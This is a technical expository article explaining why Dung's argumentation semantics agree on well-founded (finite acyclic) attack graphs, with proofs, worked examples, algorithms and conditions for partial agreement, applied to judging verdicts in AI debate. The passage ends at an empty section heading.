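# Why argumentation semantics agree on acyclic argument trees, and what that means for AI debate verdicts

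## Arguments, attacks and AI debate: the terms needed

An argumentation semantics is a rule for deciding which arguments survive when they attack one another. Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence have proposed more than ten. AI debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue in front of a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI system, who picks the winner. To do that, the judge has to decide which claims held up against the objections to them, and a semantics is a precise rule for doing so. If two sensible semantics give different results on the same dispute, the verdict depends on a choice between them that neither debater argued for and the judge may not know about. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proved in 1995 that the main semantics give the same result on a large class of disputes.

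### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic form of AI debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a difficulty in training AI systems on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise a good performance on others that they cannot do themselves. For some tasks they can do neither, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its claim may be mistaken, and someone may have to point that out too. In a debate, this exchange continues until the person can decide.

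In AI debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction in ordinary language, such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in any given setting as a question for experiment.

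Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it doesn't believe another statement would change the judge's mind.

The debate does not end when the judge feels certain. After Bob's first statement, the judge might have thought Bali was obviously right because they had forgotten about the passport. After Alice's objection, the judge might have settled on Alaska because they did not know about expedited service.

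The agents also have to defend their original answers. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debate doesn't list every consideration that bears on the question, such as Bali's beaches, the Alaskan summer, or the fact that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all points and counterpoints, which is too large to show to a person. A debate follows a single path through that tree, called its played line, and the idea is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players still gives some evidence about which moves were good.

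Researchers still use debates with two debaters and a judge, though often with stricter rules. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater one of two opposing statements, fixes the length at three rounds, and forbids conceding. When a debater may resign, a judge can take its silence as a sign that it has nothing better to offer, but when a debate ends after a fixed number of rounds, there may still be a good reply to the last statement.

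### Attack graphs and labels

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, made disputes of this kind tractable by keeping only the arguments and the attacks between them. Here, an argument is a claim together with its reason, treated as a single node. "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive" is one argument. An attack is a one-way relation between two arguments. If b attacks a, accepting b is a reason to reject a. The arguments of a dispute and the attacks between them form an attack graph, which Dung calls an "argumentation framework". Formally, it is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of ordered pairs from A, with (b, a) in R when b attacks a.

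This simplicity depends on somebody drawing the graph first. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, separates three steps: constructing the arguments and attacks, working out which arguments to accept, and drawing the conclusions. A semantics does only the second step. If a judge mistakes an irrelevant remark for an attack, no semantics will correct the error.

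If each statement in the vacation debate attacks the one before it, Bali attacks Alaska, the passport objection attacks Bali, and the expedited service reply attacks the passport objection. This makes a chain of four arguments and three one-way attacks. The chain is a simplification, because Alaska and Bali are rival destinations and could also be said to attack each other. That reading becomes important when we consider the exact rules of debate protocols.

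A simple way to evaluate such a graph is to label each argument *in*, *out* or *undecided*. An argument is *in* when all its attackers are *out*, *out* when at least one attacker is *in*, and *undecided* otherwise. An argument with no attackers is therefore *in*, because the first condition holds trivially.

The chain can now be labelled by hand, starting from the end:

1. Nothing attacks the statement about expedited service, so it is in.
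2. The passport objection has an attacker that is in, so it is out.
3. Bali's only attacker is out, so Bali is in.
4. Alaska has an attacker that is in, so Alaska is out.

Bob wins, and the traveller goes to Bali. In the third step, Bali survives a good objection because the expedited service defeats that objection. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, calls this reinstatement.

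The labels depend on where the debate stops. When Alaska is the only statement, it is in. Once Bob says Bali, Alaska is out. Once Alice raises the passport, Bali is out and Alaska is in again. Each new statement at the end of the chain reverses every label before it, so on a chain the winner is whoever spoke last. Dung wanted to make exact the principle in an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The labels hold only for the statements in the graph. If Alice could add that the plane leaves in ten days, the labels would all reverse again, and Alaska would win.

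The procedure just used works on any finite graph. It labels unattacked arguments in and the arguments they attack out. It then labels an argument in if all its attackers are out, labels out whatever that argument attacks, and repeats until a round changes nothing. Any argument still without a label is undecided. This is the grounded labelling, which labels an argument in or out only when the graph forces that label.

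### Four kinds of extension

Dung worked with sets of arguments, rather than the labels used in the last few paragraphs. A semantics in his sense picks out certain sets, called extensions, whose members a reasoner may accept together. The definitions below use S for a set of arguments and S⁺ for the set of all arguments that some member of S attacks.

- S is conflict-free when no member of S attacks a member of S, that is, S ∩ S⁺ = ∅.
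- S defends an argument a when S attacks every attacker of a; F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends.
- S is admissible when it is conflict-free and defends all its own members, S ⊆ F(S).
- A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends, S = F(S).
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
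- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, S⁺ = A \ S.

The vacation chain has four arguments and so sixteen possible sets. Eight of them are conflict-free, but only three of those defend all their members and so are admissible: the empty set (trivially, as it has nothing to defend), the set containing just the expedited service, and the set containing the expedited service and Bali. The set containing Alaska and the passport objection, which is Alice's whole case, is conflict-free but not admissible, because nothing in it attacks the point about expedited service.

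The first two are not complete, because each defends an argument that it leaves out. The empty set defends the expedited service, which nothing attacks, and the expedited service defends Bali. So {Bali, expedited service}, Bob's whole case, is the only complete extension, and hence the grounded one. It is also preferred, because it is the largest admissible set, and stable, because it attacks both arguments outside it.

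Each complete extension gives a labelling in which its members are in, the arguments it attacks are out, and the rest are undecided. This labelling obeys the labelling rules, and every labelling that obeys them comes from exactly one complete extension. The grounded extension corresponds to the labelling with the fewest arguments in and the most undecided, preferred extensions to labellings where the set of arguments that are in is as large as it can be, and stable extensions to labellings that leave nothing undecided. Caminada suggests reading each complete labelling as a reasonable position somebody could take in the dispute, which others may disagree with but cannot show to be incoherent.

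Grounded semantics suits a cautious reasoner, who accepts only what they must. Preferred semantics suits a bolder one, who accepts as much as they can defend. Stable semantics does not allow abstaining on any argument. Every attack graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but some graphs have no stable extension.

### Two arguments that attack each other

The differences between the semantics don't affect the result on the vacation chain, but they do on a standard two-argument example known as the Nixon diamond. The first argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The second is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other.

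Three labellings obey the rules. The Quaker argument can be in and the Republican argument out, the reverse can hold, or both can be undecided. The last is allowed because neither argument then has an attacker that is in, and neither has all its attackers out. The step-by-step procedure cannot start, because it begins from unattacked arguments and there are none here.

| Semantics | Extensions of the vacation chain | Extensions of the Nixon graph |
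|---|---|---|
| Complete | {Bali, expedited service} | the empty set; {Quaker}; {Republican} |
| Grounded | {Bali, expedited service} | the empty set |
| Preferred | {Bali, expedited service} | {Quaker}; {Republican} |
| Stable | {Bali, expedited service} | {Quaker}; {Republican} |

If these are the only two arguments anyone can find in a debate on whether Nixon was a pacifist, a judge who follows grounded semantics accepts neither and cannot name a winner. A judge who follows preferred or stable semantics gets two extensions, each favoring a different debater, and needs a further rule to reach one verdict. If the rule is to accept only arguments that belong to every extension, the judge accepts neither. If it is to accept any argument that belongs to at least one, the judge accepts both, even though they contradict each other. The definitions are not at fault, because the two arguments are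 evenly matched in the graph and the semantics are different policies for handling that.

All four semantics can agree even when two arguments attack each other. Dung's opening example is a quarrel between citizens of two countries at war about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that refuses to recognise it. The second answers that the first government refuses recognition too. These two arguments attack each other, as in the Nixon graph, and neither speaker can claim victory. Then the first adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which justifies withholding recognition and so attacks the second speaker's argument. Nothing attacks this third argument, so it is in, the second speaker's argument is out, and the first speaker's opening argument is in. All four semantics give this same single extension.

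### Trees, cycles and endless sequences

A path is a sequence of arguments in which each attacks the next, and a cycle is a path of at least one attack that returns to its starting point. The Nixon graph has a cycle of length two, and an argument that attacked itself would form a cycle of length one. A graph without cycles, such as the vacation chain, is acyclic.

An attack tree is an acyclic graph with one root claim, in which every other argument attacks exactly one argument. It naturally represents a debate where every statement after the first replies to one earlier statement. A chain is an attack tree without branches. Not every acyclic graph is a tree. If Bob had offered both Bali and Lisbon as alternatives to Alaska, the passport objection would attack both alternatives, so the graph would not be a tree, but it would still have no cycle.

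Dung's theorem requires the attack graph to be well-founded, which is slightly different from being acyclic. A graph is well-founded when it contains no endless sequence of arguments a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on in which each argument after the first attacks the one before it. A cycle always produces such a sequence, because one can go round it forever. For example, the Republican argument attacks the Quaker argument, which attacks the Republican argument, and so on. In a finite graph, only a cycle can produce one, because a sequence that never repeats must run out of arguments. A finite graph is therefore well-founded exactly when it is acyclic, as Baroni and colleagues note.

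An infinite graph can have no cycles and still behave like the Nixon graph. One example is an endless dispute in which a new argument rebuts each previous one. There is no final, unattacked argument, so the grounded extension is empty. If the arguments are numbered in order, the even-numbered ones form a stable extension, and so do the odd-numbered ones. Each side can therefore defend its whole case.

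### The question for AI debate

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) treats the choice of a rule for picking the winner as a design problem, with AI safety among its motives. One party sets the rule, and the debaters, who only want to win, choose their strategies in response. Choosing a semantics seems to be a similar decision, and a difficult one, because the designer would have to justify preferring a cautious semantics to a bold one, or the reverse, before any debate took place. But if the disputes in a domain always have a shape on which the semantics agree, it does not matter which one the designer picks, as Baroni and colleagues point out for applications in general.

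Researchers are still looking for graph shapes that guarantee agreement. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives new sufficient conditions for two of the four semantics to coincide. It also cites a result that no efficient general test for whether they coincide exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Well-foundedness, the oldest known condition and the simplest to state, guarantees that all four semantics agree.

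It is hard to tell whether an AI debate meets this condition. A transcript is finite, and we can draw it as a chain in which each statement attacks the one before, as above. But the judge wants to know about the arguments that bear on the question, including those that nobody had time to make, and some of these may attack each other or form a longer cycle. This leaves open when a debate's verdict is independent of the choice of semantics.

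## Dung's theorem and its proof

Dung calls an attack graph well-founded if it has no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before (Definition 29). By his Theorem 30, every such graph has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. Because this extension is stable, no argument is left undecided.

The sequence in the definition runs backwards, from an argument to one of its attackers, then to an attacker of that attacker. An infinite graph can be well-founded. Suppose there is an argument for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each attacks the next. Going back from argument 50 leads to 49, then 48, and finally to 0, which nothing attacks. Reversing every attack gives the endless dispute described earlier, which is not well-founded.

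### A tree of six arguments

Suppose a council is deciding whether to reopen a footbridge, and hears the following arguments:

- c: The bridge can reopen, since an engineer inspected it and passed it.
- x: The inspection doesn't count, since the engineer had no licence.
- p: She did have one, since her name is in the register of licensed engineers.
- y: The inspection is out of date, since the river flooded a week later.
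- q: The flood doesn't matter, since the water never reached the bridge.
- r: It did reach the bridge, since photographs from that day show water over the deck.

Here x and y attack c, p attacks x, q attacks y, and r attacks q. Nothing attacks p or r, so they are in, and x and q are out. Since q is the only attacker of y, y is in and c is out. To defend c, the council had to answer both complaints, but it has answered the one about the licence and not the one about the flood.

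Checking every set gives the same result. Six arguments make 64 possible sets, and 21 of these are conflict-free. Only six are admissible: the subsets of {p, r, y} that contain r whenever they contain y. Of these, only {p, r, y} contains every argument it defends, so it is the only complete extension.

### Dung's proof

Let G be the grounded extension, and let U be the set of arguments outside G that G does not attack. These are the arguments that the grounded labelling leaves undecided. Dung proves by contradiction that U is empty, so he supposes that it has a member, a₀.

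1. G contains every argument it defends. Since a₀ is not in G, G does not defend it. So a₀ has an attacker, a₁, that G does not attack.
2. If a₁ were in G, then G would attack a₀. But a₀ is in U, so G does not attack it. Hence a₁ is not in G.
3. So a₁ is outside G, and G does not attack it, which means that a₁ is in U too.

The same steps give a₁ an attacker a₂ in U, a₂ an attacker a₃ in U, and so on without end. A well-founded graph has no such sequence, so U must be empty. Every argument is therefore either in G or attacked by G. Since G is also conflict-free, it is a stable extension.

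If c were undecided on the bridge tree, it would need an undecided attacker. If that attacker were y, then y would need an undecided attacker, which could only be q, and q would need one, which could only be r. But nothing attacks r, so r can't be undecided. If the attacker were x, it would need p to be undecided, but nothing attacks p either. In a finite graph with cycles, the chain of undecided attackers could continue forever, but only by eventually going round a cycle of undecided arguments.

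### The steps Dung leaves out

Dung proves that G is stable. The theorem also rules out any other complete extension, but he leaves that step to the reader.

Let E be any complete extension. G is the smallest complete extension, so E contains all of G. Suppose E also contains an argument e outside G. Since G is stable, some member of G attacks e. That member is also in E, so E attacks one of its own members. But complete extensions are conflict-free, so no such e exists and E = G.

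Every preferred extension is complete, so G is the only candidate, and at least one preferred extension must exist. In a finite graph, we can find one by starting from the empty set, which is always admissible, and moving to larger admissible sets until there are none. For infinite graphs, proving that one exists requires Zorn's lemma, a result from set theory, as *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) notes. Every stable extension is preferred, so G is also the only stable extension.

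We still need to show that G is conflict-free and that every complete extension contains it. Dung defines the grounded extension G as the smallest set S with F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. Complete extensions are the conflict-free sets S with F(S) = S, so each of them contains G. Dung's proof that G is the smallest complete extension consists only of the word "Obvious", but the result also depends on G being conflict-free, which has to be checked.

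Applying F to a conflict-free set always gives another conflict-free set. Suppose S is conflict-free but F(S) contains two arguments, a and a′, where a attacks a′. Since S defends a′, some b in S attacks a. Since S defends a, some b′ in S attacks b. Then b and b′ are both in S and b′ attacks b, which contradicts the assumption that S is conflict-free. The empty set is conflict-free, so F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on are too. These sets only grow, and in a finite graph they stop growing at G, so G is conflict-free. On the bridge tree, the sets are {p, r}, then {p, r, y}, then {p, r, y} again.

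In an infinite graph, a finite number of steps may not be enough. Suppose a claim has infinitely many attackers, each followed by a chain of replies, with 1 argument in the first chain, 3 in the second, 5 in the third, and so on. Every chain ends, so the graph is well-founded, but no finite number of steps deals with all the attackers. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) describes how the construction continues in such cases along the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

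In the same theorem, Dung also wrongly claimed that the complete extensions of a graph always form a complete semilattice, a structure in which, among other things, any collection of them has a greatest lower bound. Young (2017), in *The Complete Extensions do not form a Complete Semilattice*, gave two counterexamples and clarified the proof that the grounded extension is the smallest complete one. Theorem 30 needs only the correct part. Young (2018), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, wrote out the proofs from this part of the 1995 paper in full. *A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic* (2021) reports that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL verified central properties of the semantics, mostly automatically and within seconds.

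### A proof that builds the labels

The proof by contradiction covers infinite graphs but does not show how to find the labels. For finite acyclic graphs, another proof does. Define the height of an argument as the number of attacks on the longest path that ends at it. An unattacked argument has height 0. On the bridge tree, p and r have height 0, x and q have height 1, y has height 2 and c has height 3. Every path in a finite acyclic graph ends, so every argument has a height, which is greater than the height of any of its attackers.

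The claim is that exactly one labelling obeys the rules and that it leaves nothing undecided. The proof goes by induction on height:

- An argument of height 0 has no attackers, so it must be in.
- Now take an argument of height h, and suppose that every argument of lower height can have only one label, which is either in or out. All the attackers have lower height, so their labels are fixed. If they are all out, the argument must be in. If at least one is in, the argument must be out.

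Labelling the arguments in order of increasing height leaves only one possible label for each, and the resulting labelling obeys the rules. Each such labelling corresponds to exactly one complete extension, so there is only one complete extension. As the only one, it is both the smallest and the largest, which makes it both grounded and preferred. It is also stable, because it leaves no argument undecided.

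This also explains why the agreement goes beyond the four semantics that Dung compared. Several later semantics choose among the complete extensions by a further standard. Semi-stable semantics, for instance, selects those that leave as few arguments undecided as possible. When there is only one complete extension, these semantics all select it. Baroni and colleagues count seven semantics that agree on every finite acyclic graph: the four already defined, semi-stable semantics, ideal semantics and CF2, which does not require its extensions to be admissible.

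The agreement does not cover every semantics. Naive semantics accepts any conflict-free set that cannot grow without a conflict, regardless of the direction of attacks. It gives five extensions on the bridge tree, including {p, c, q}, which reopens the bridge and ignores the photographs.

### Computing the labels

The induction shows why the step-by-step procedure from the vacation debate labels every argument in a finite acyclic graph. On a chain, each round labels one argument "in" and its target "out", so a chain of 1,000 arguments takes 500 rounds. If a program reads the whole graph in every round, the work grows with the square of the chain's length.

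Keeping a count for each argument avoids the rereading:

1. For each argument, record how many of its attackers are not yet out. Put the arguments with a count of zero on a list.
2. Take an argument off the list and label it in. Label out everything it attacks, unless it is out already.
3. For each argument that has just become out, lower the count of everything it attacks by one. If a count reaches zero, add that argument to the list.
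4. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

On the bridge tree, the counts start at 0 for p and r, 1 for x, q and y, and 2 for c. Taking p off the list puts x out and lowers c's count to 1. Taking r off puts q out and lowers y's count to 0, so y joins the list. Taking y off puts c out and leaves the list empty.

The program handles each argument once and follows each attack once, so its running time is proportional to |A| + |R|, the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. Nofal, Atkinson and Dunne (2021), in *Computing Grounded Extensions Of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, give an algorithm with this running time for the grounded extension of any finite attack graph. An attack tree with n arguments has n − 1 attacks, so the time grows in proportion to n. On an acyclic graph, the grounded extension is also the only preferred and the only stable extension, so the program finds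 all three without searching through sets of arguments.

Checking a single label often requires only part of the graph. To confirm that c is out, the council needs to look only at r, q and y, and can ignore the dispute about the licence. To confirm that an argument is in, the council has to find a successful reply to every attacker.

### What the labels leave open

Since the graph contains only arguments and attacks, the labels do not depend on whether the claims are true. On the bridge tree, p is in because nobody questioned the register, and p would still be in if the register were wrong.

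As in the vacation debate, one more argument can reverse the result. If a resident points out that the photographs show a different bridge, r is out and c is in. The theorem holds for the trees with and without the resident's argument, but their extensions give opposite answers to the council's question. So agreement between the semantics is not evidence that the debaters have found all the relevant arguments.

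Whether the theorem applies can depend on how someone draws the attacks. If they treat q and r as contradicting each other, as Alaska and Bali might, and draw an attack in both directions, the attacks form a cycle and the theorem no longer applies.

All attacks also count equally. If nobody answers a weak objection to c, it defeats c just as a decisive one would. Dung expected that some attacks would be stronger than others and left the question to later work. A judge who thinks an objection is weak can leave it out of the graph, but the theorem doesn't help with that decision.

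When an argument is out, its conclusion may still be right. Here c is out, which means that this inspection is not a good reason to reopen the bridge. A second inspection, done after the flood, would be a new argument for the same conclusion, and it could be in while c stays out. In an AI debate, this matters when a debater gives a bad reason for a correct answer.

### The same result in logic programming

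Logic programmers have a closely related result. A logic program is a list of rules such as "y ← not q", which means that y holds if the program cannot derive q. This use of "not" is called negation as failure. Caminada, Sá and colleagues (2014), in *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming Semantics and Argumentation Semantics*, turn an attack graph into a program by writing one rule for each argument, with a "not" in front of each attacker. The bridge tree becomes:

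- p ←
- r ←
- x ← not p
- q ← not r
- y ← not q
- c ← not x, not y

The stable model semantics is one of several ways to decide what such a program makes true. To test whether a set of statements M is a stable model, we delete every rule that contains "not b" for some b in M, then delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. M is a stable model if the resulting rules derive exactly the statements in M. For M = {p, r, y}, we delete the rules for x, q and c, and the rest derive p, r and y, so M is a stable model. For M = {p, c, q}, we delete only the rules for x and y. The rest also derive r, so M is not a stable model.

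The well-founded semantics of logic programs builds one model from the conclusions the program forces, and may leave some statements undefined. Its name is confusing here because it applies to every program, including those whose argument graphs are not well-founded. It corresponds to grounded semantics, while stable models correspond to stable extensions. Caminada and colleagues also list counterparts for complete and preferred extensions.

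The counterpart of an acyclic graph is a stratified program. A program is stratified if we can assign each statement a whole-number level so that, in every rule, the statements under a "not" have a lower level than the conclusion and the other conditions have no higher level. On the bridge tree, the heights plus one serve as levels. Recursion is allowed, as in a rule that a town is reachable if a neighbouring town is reachable, but a statement may not depend on its own negation. The pair "a ← not b" and "b ← not a", which is the Nixon graph written as a program, breaks this condition. It has two stable models, while the well-founded semantics leaves both statements undefined.

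Dung proved that a stratified program always gives a well-founded attack graph when each argument consists of a conclusion and the negated assumptions used to derive it. By Theorem 30, the stable and well-founded semantics therefore agree on every stratified program. He notes that this agreement was already known, and presents his proof as simpler and more helpful for understanding why it holds.

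Dung also wrote the evaluation of arguments as a logic program with two rules. An argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and it is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it. The graph supplies the facts about which arguments attack which. The program is not stratified in general, because being acceptable depends on not being defeated, which depends on being acceptable. In a finite acyclic graph, however, each argument's status depends only on the status of its attackers, and this chain ends at the unattacked arguments. Dung proved that the program's stable models match the graph's stable extensions, so on the bridge tree the program has one stable model, in which p, r and y are acceptable and x, q and c are defeated.

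## Where the agreement between semantics stops

Theorem 30 covers every finite graph without cycles, but in an infinite graph, having no cycles is not enough.

### An endless line of replies

In the endless dispute mentioned earlier, with arguments A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each Aᵢ₊₁ attacks Aᵢ. Every attack goes from a higher-numbered argument to a lower-numbered one, so no path returns to its start. Young uses this graph to show that an acyclic graph need not be well-founded.

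Its grounded extension is empty. To find all the complete labellings, we can try each label for A₀:

- If A₀ is in, its only attacker A₁ must be out. That requires A₂ to be in, which requires A₃ to be out, and so on. All the even-numbered arguments are in.
- If A₀ is out, A₁ must be in, A₂ out, A₃ in, and so on. All the odd-numbered arguments are in.
- If A₀ is undecided, A₁ must be undecided too, since any other label for A₁ would settle A₀. The same holds for A₂ and every later argument.

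The first two labellings leave no argument undecided, so they give the two stable extensions mentioned earlier. The line has three complete extensions, two of them preferred and stable, as in the Nixon graph.

If the two sides of the Nixon dispute keep repeating themselves, and we count each repetition as a new argument, the cycle unrolls into the endless line. Unrolling a cycle can change the number of stable extensions. Suppose that Ann says Ben is an unreliable witness, Ben says the same of Carl, and Carl says the same of Ann. If Ann's statement is in, Ben's is out, Carl's is in, and so Ann's is out, which is a contradiction. Starting with Ann's statement out also leads to a contradiction, so all three are undecided and there is no stable extension. This cycle also unrolls into the endless line, which has two stable extensions.

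The semantics agree again if the line is cut at any Aₙ, because Aₙ then has no attacker. A₀ is in if n is even and out if n is odd, so the verdict depends on where the line is cut.

The difficulty does not come from the number of attackers or from the graph being infinite. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) calls a graph finitary when each argument has only finitely many attackers, and the endless line meets this definition because each of its arguments has just one. Some infinite graphs are well-founded, so they avoid the difficulty.

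Infinite graphs also allow semantics that accept only infinite extensions. *Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)* (2025) motivates them with a graph in which one argument b attacks infinitely many others and they all attack b. The set {b} is a stable extension, but a reasoner might find it odd to give up infinitely many arguments for one. These semantics can differ from the others even on a well-founded graph. If a single unattacked argument attacks infinitely many others, the only complete extension has one member, so no extension qualifies.

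### Cycles that do no harm

The four semantics can disagree on a finite graph only if it contains a cycle, but they agree on many graphs that do. In Dung's quarrel about the blocked negotiations, the first speaker's opening argument, i₁, and the second speaker's reply, a, attack each other and so form a cycle. The semantics still agree, because the first speaker's later remark about terrorism, i₂, defeats a from outside the cycle.

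Whether a cycle matters can change during a debate. Suppose that Alaska and Bali attack each other in the vacation debate, since the traveller can only go to one of them. When Alice raises her passport objection to Bali, the objection is in, Bali is out and Alaska is in, so the four semantics agree. Then Bob mentions expedited service. His reply is in and the passport objection is out, so nothing breaks the tie between Alaska and Bali, and the semantics no longer agree. Grounded semantics accepts only Bob's reply, while preferred and stable semantics give two extensions, one with each destination.

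### The exact test

The four semantics give the same extensions on a graph exactly when its grounded labelling leaves no argument undecided. To prove this, let G be the grounded extension, as before.

Suppose first that nothing is undecided. Then G attacks every argument outside it, so G is stable. The earlier proof that no other complete extension exists relied only on G being stable, so it applies here too. Every preferred or stable extension is complete, so G is the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

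Now suppose the four semantics agree. Grounded semantics always gives only G, so stable semantics must also give only G. A stable extension attacks every argument outside it, so G leaves no argument undecided.

Neither half involves cycles or the size of the graph. Theorem 30 uses well-foundedness only to show that no argument is undecided. Baroni and colleagues call graphs that pass the test "determined".

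They also describe these graphs by their shape, using components. A component is a group of arguments with a path from each member to every other, made as large as possible. An argument that lies on no cycle is a component by itself. The following procedure decides whether a finite graph is determined:

1. Find the components that no argument outside them attacks.
2. If one of them has several members, or consists of an argument that attacks itself, stop. The graph is not determined.
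3. Otherwise, accept the arguments in these components. Delete them and everything they attack, and go back to step 1 with the rest of the graph.

If the procedure deletes the whole graph, the graph is determined. In the negotiation quarrel, it accepts i₂ and deletes a, leaving only i₁. In the Nixon graph, it stops at once because the only component has two members. Cycles therefore prevent agreement between the semantics only if they remain after the procedure has dealt with everything that attacks them.

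### One extension is not enough

The test takes little computation on a finite graph. The counting program from the previous section also works on graphs with cycles, and if it leaves any argument without a label, the four semantics disagree.

Whether the graph has just one complete extension is a different question, as an argument that attacks itself shows. A note on a notice board might read, "Ignore everything on this board, since anyone can pin things here." If we treat the note as a single argument, a, then a attacks itself and has no other attacker.

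The set {a} is not conflict-free, so the empty set is the only candidate. The empty set is complete because it does not defend a against its attacker. It is therefore the graph's only complete extension, and it is also grounded and preferred. It is not stable, since it does not attack a. The graph of the three witnesses who accuse each other also has a single complete extension and no stable one.

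Having exactly one complete extension is thus necessary but not sufficient for agreement, and it is also much harder to check. Dvořák (2017) proves in *On the Complexity of the Uniqueness Problem in Abstract Argumentation* that deciding whether a finite graph has exactly one complete extension is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP when every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, which in this case is a pair of different complete extensions. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them.

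Dvořák's proof turns a logical formula into an attack graph. Each variable becomes two arguments, one for true and one for false, which attack each other like the Nixon arguments. The grounded extension is always empty, and a second complete extension exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A fast way to check whether the graph has only one complete extension would therefore also quickly check whether a formula can be true, which is a famously hard problem.

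The exact test avoids this search. If the grounded labelling leaves any argument undecided, we know, without counting the complete extensions, that the semantics disagree.

A judge who needs only the root claim's label can sometimes get it even when the semantics disagree about other arguments. Every complete extension contains G, so if G contains the root, every complete, preferred and stable extension does too, and if G attacks the root, they all attack it. Unresolved conflicts elsewhere in the graph then don't affect the root's label, with one exception. If the graph contains a self-attacking argument, like the note on the notice board, and no accepted argument attacks it, no stable extension exists and stable semantics gives no verdict on any argument, including the root.

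### Partial agreement

When a graph fails the test, some semantics may still agree with each other. Dung defines two weaker properties. A graph is coherent when every preferred extension is stable, so preferred and stable semantics give the same result. It is relatively grounded when the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that all preferred extensions share. In a relatively grounded graph, a judge who accepts only those shared arguments gives the same verdicts as a judge who follows grounded semantics.

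Dung's conditions for these properties depend on whether paths have odd or even length. An argument b indirectly attacks a if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from b to a, and indirectly defends a if a path with an even number does. If b does both, b is controversial with respect to a. Dung calls a graph uncontroversial if it has no controversial arguments, and limited controversial if it has no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before.

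Theorem 33 has two parts:

- Every limited controversial graph is coherent.
- Every uncontroversial graph is coherent and relatively grounded.

A finite graph is limited controversial exactly when it has no cycle of odd length. Each argument on an odd cycle reaches itself through an odd number of attacks going round once and an even number going round twice. It is therefore controversial with respect to itself, and repeating it gives an endless sequence. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) attributes the result for graphs without odd cycles to Dunne and Bench-Capon.

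Dung proves the first part by contradiction. Suppose that a preferred extension E is not stable, and consider the arguments that E neither contains nor attacks. If one of them has no attacker among the rest, adding it to E gives a larger admissible set. Otherwise, choose one of them, a, with respect to which no other argument is controversial. Add a smallest set of arguments that attacks a's attackers, then repeat this for each new set. Every argument added indirectly defends a. If one of them, b, attacked another, b would also indirectly attack a and so be controversial with respect to a. The new arguments therefore do not attack each other, and adding them to E gives a larger admissible set. Both cases contradict the assumption that E is preferred.

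The Nixon graph is uncontroversial. Its preferred extensions are both stable, and they share no argument, which matches the empty grounded extension. A retrospective article written 25 years after Dung's paper gives a larger example from an online debate on vaccination, in simplified form:

- A: We should adopt vaccination programmes, because they can save many lives.
- B: We should not, because independent sources report serious side effects.
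- C: Major medical organisations say that these sources are unreliable.
- D: The sources say that the organisations are unreliable, because of conflicts of interest.

Here A and B attack each other, as do C and D, and C attacks B. The stable extensions are {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, and these are also the preferred extensions. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. All the cycles are even and the graph is uncontroversial, so the semantics agree to the extent that Theorem 33 guarantees, but they do not settle whether to adopt the programmes.

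Limited controversy on its own secures less. Suppose that a hotel has had a burglary:

- The thief left by the front door, since the porter saw him go.
- The thief left by the back door, since the cook saw him go.
- The thief is still in the hotel, since nobody saw him leave.
- The guests can go back to bed, since there is no danger.

The porter's and the cook's stories attack each other, and both attack the claim that the thief is still inside. That claim attacks the advice to go back to bed. The graph has no odd cycle, so it is coherent, and its two preferred extensions are both stable. Each contains the advice and one of the two stories. But the grounded extension is empty. A judge who accepts what both preferred extensions share therefore accepts the advice, while a judge who follows grounded semantics leaves it undecided. The porter's story is controversial with respect to the claim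 that the thief is inside, because it attacks both that claim and the cook's story, which also attacks the claim.

Odd cycles don't always break coherence. If Alaska, Bali and Hawaii are rival destinations, each attacks the other two, which creates an odd cycle. Yet preferred and stable semantics both give three extensions, one for each destination. Baroni and colleagues show that preferred, stable, semi-stable and CF2 semantics agree whenever no argument attacks itself and every attack within a cycle is mutual. They note that this holds when arguments attack each other only by having contradictory conclusions. The witnesses' cycle does break coherence, because each witness attacks the credibility of another who doesn't attack back.

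### Later semantics on finite acyclic graphs

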